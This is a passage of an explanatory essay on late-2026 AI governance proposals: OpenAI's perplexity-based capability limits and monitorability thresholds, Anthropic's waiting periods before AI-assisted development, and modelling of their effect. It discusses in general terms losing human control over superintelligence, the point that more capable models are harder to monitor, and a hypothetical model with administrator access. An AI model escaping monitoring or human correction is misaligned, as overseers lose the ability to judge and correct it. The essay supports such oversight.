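In November 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic proposed rules that depend less on the category of risk or the context. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his proposal on November 22. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026), he wants developers to commit to common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. He warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027. He didn't say what the initial limit should be or when it might take effect.

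Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and the company, developed the idea. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* summarises its two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may exceed human ability, which can change as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

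OpenAI's reason for a limit is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people were far from understanding it. This risk is neither misuse nor misalignment, since people might lose the ability to judge or correct what an aligned system did even if it had no hostile users. None of the four arguments under the combined rule clearly covers this risk, although the argument about the model itself could be extended to include it.

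The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *N* tokens, if *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next at position *i*, the perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ).

A lower perplexity means better prediction. If a passage had two tokens, and the model gave one a probability of 1/2 and the other 1/8, the perplexity would be 4, meaning the model did as well, on average, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

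A great advantage of using perplexity in halt provisions is that developers can measure it during pretraining. They could stop a run when perplexity fell to an agreed value, before anyone had used the model or connected it to anything. Such a limit avoids the main weakness of rules about use. It also reduces the danger of theft, because the company would not train a more capable model that someone could steal.

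But perplexity measures only part of what makes a model dangerous. According to a second InfoCom report, which cites TechCrunch, Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, and that different companies' values are hard to compare. OpenAI has published its progress on the measure, but the values come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them. Two models could have the same perplexity even if one answered immediately and the other reasoned for hours and had an administrator's password.

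OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other evaluations. It wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) because it has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. It does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

Amodei published a broader set of proposals on the same day in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He proposes laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that companies would have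 to assess the risks before training an advanced model or deploying it internally. That would extend legal duties to activities that current laws cover only in part.

Under the proposals' fifth principle, as InfoCom describes it, a model's training or operation could be blocked if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the mandatory tests, so companies would no longer be the only judges of their own models.

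The proposed speed limit is closer to a context-based halt. After training a powerful new model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would apply only to that use, because of what the model could affect, and would not require showing that the model was misaligned or that anyone planned to misuse it. Anthropic is adopting a shorter wait of 14 days, which it may lengthen. Amodei argues that a short wait would still stop a company from putting each new model straight to work on its successor.

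Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested waiting periods in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect was small because researchers could keep working with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one.

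Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two before critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk. In the longer of the two simulated waits, each day of waiting produced about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, a company would have to wait about 174 days to gain a year. It would probably have to wait longer, because the shorter wait produced about 2.6 days of delay per day, so the return seems to fall as the wait grows. These estimates depend on one speculative model of progress. A wait could also be worthwhile even if it did little to delay superintelligence, since it gives testers two or three months to find faults before a new model can affect its successor.

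A 14-day waiting period has the advantage of applying to every new frontier model, whether or not the developer declares that it has crossed a threshold. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A doubling can also meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but that threshold compares actual progress with the pace the company expected and with its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, progress that is much faster than it would be without AI tools is not enough if actual progress is constant or slowing. METR's finding therefore doesn't by itself trigger Anthropic's commitments to delay.

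Some lawmakers want a limit that doesn't depend on safeguards. Common Dreams reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. The ban would remove the need to judge safety arguments about such systems, but someone would still have to decide which systems it covered. It also wouldn't cover a model that fell short of superintelligence but was good enough at hacking to cause severe harm.

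The same is true of OpenAI's more flexible limits. If the agreed perplexity limit were strict enough, the developer in the hypothetical case would have stopped pretraining before its model learned to find unknown flaws. If it were looser, the developer would still have to decide what to do with the model during testing, internal use and release. A capability limit can set the point at which all developers must stop and show that their safeguards are adequate, but below that point they still need rules about who can access a model and what it can connect to.
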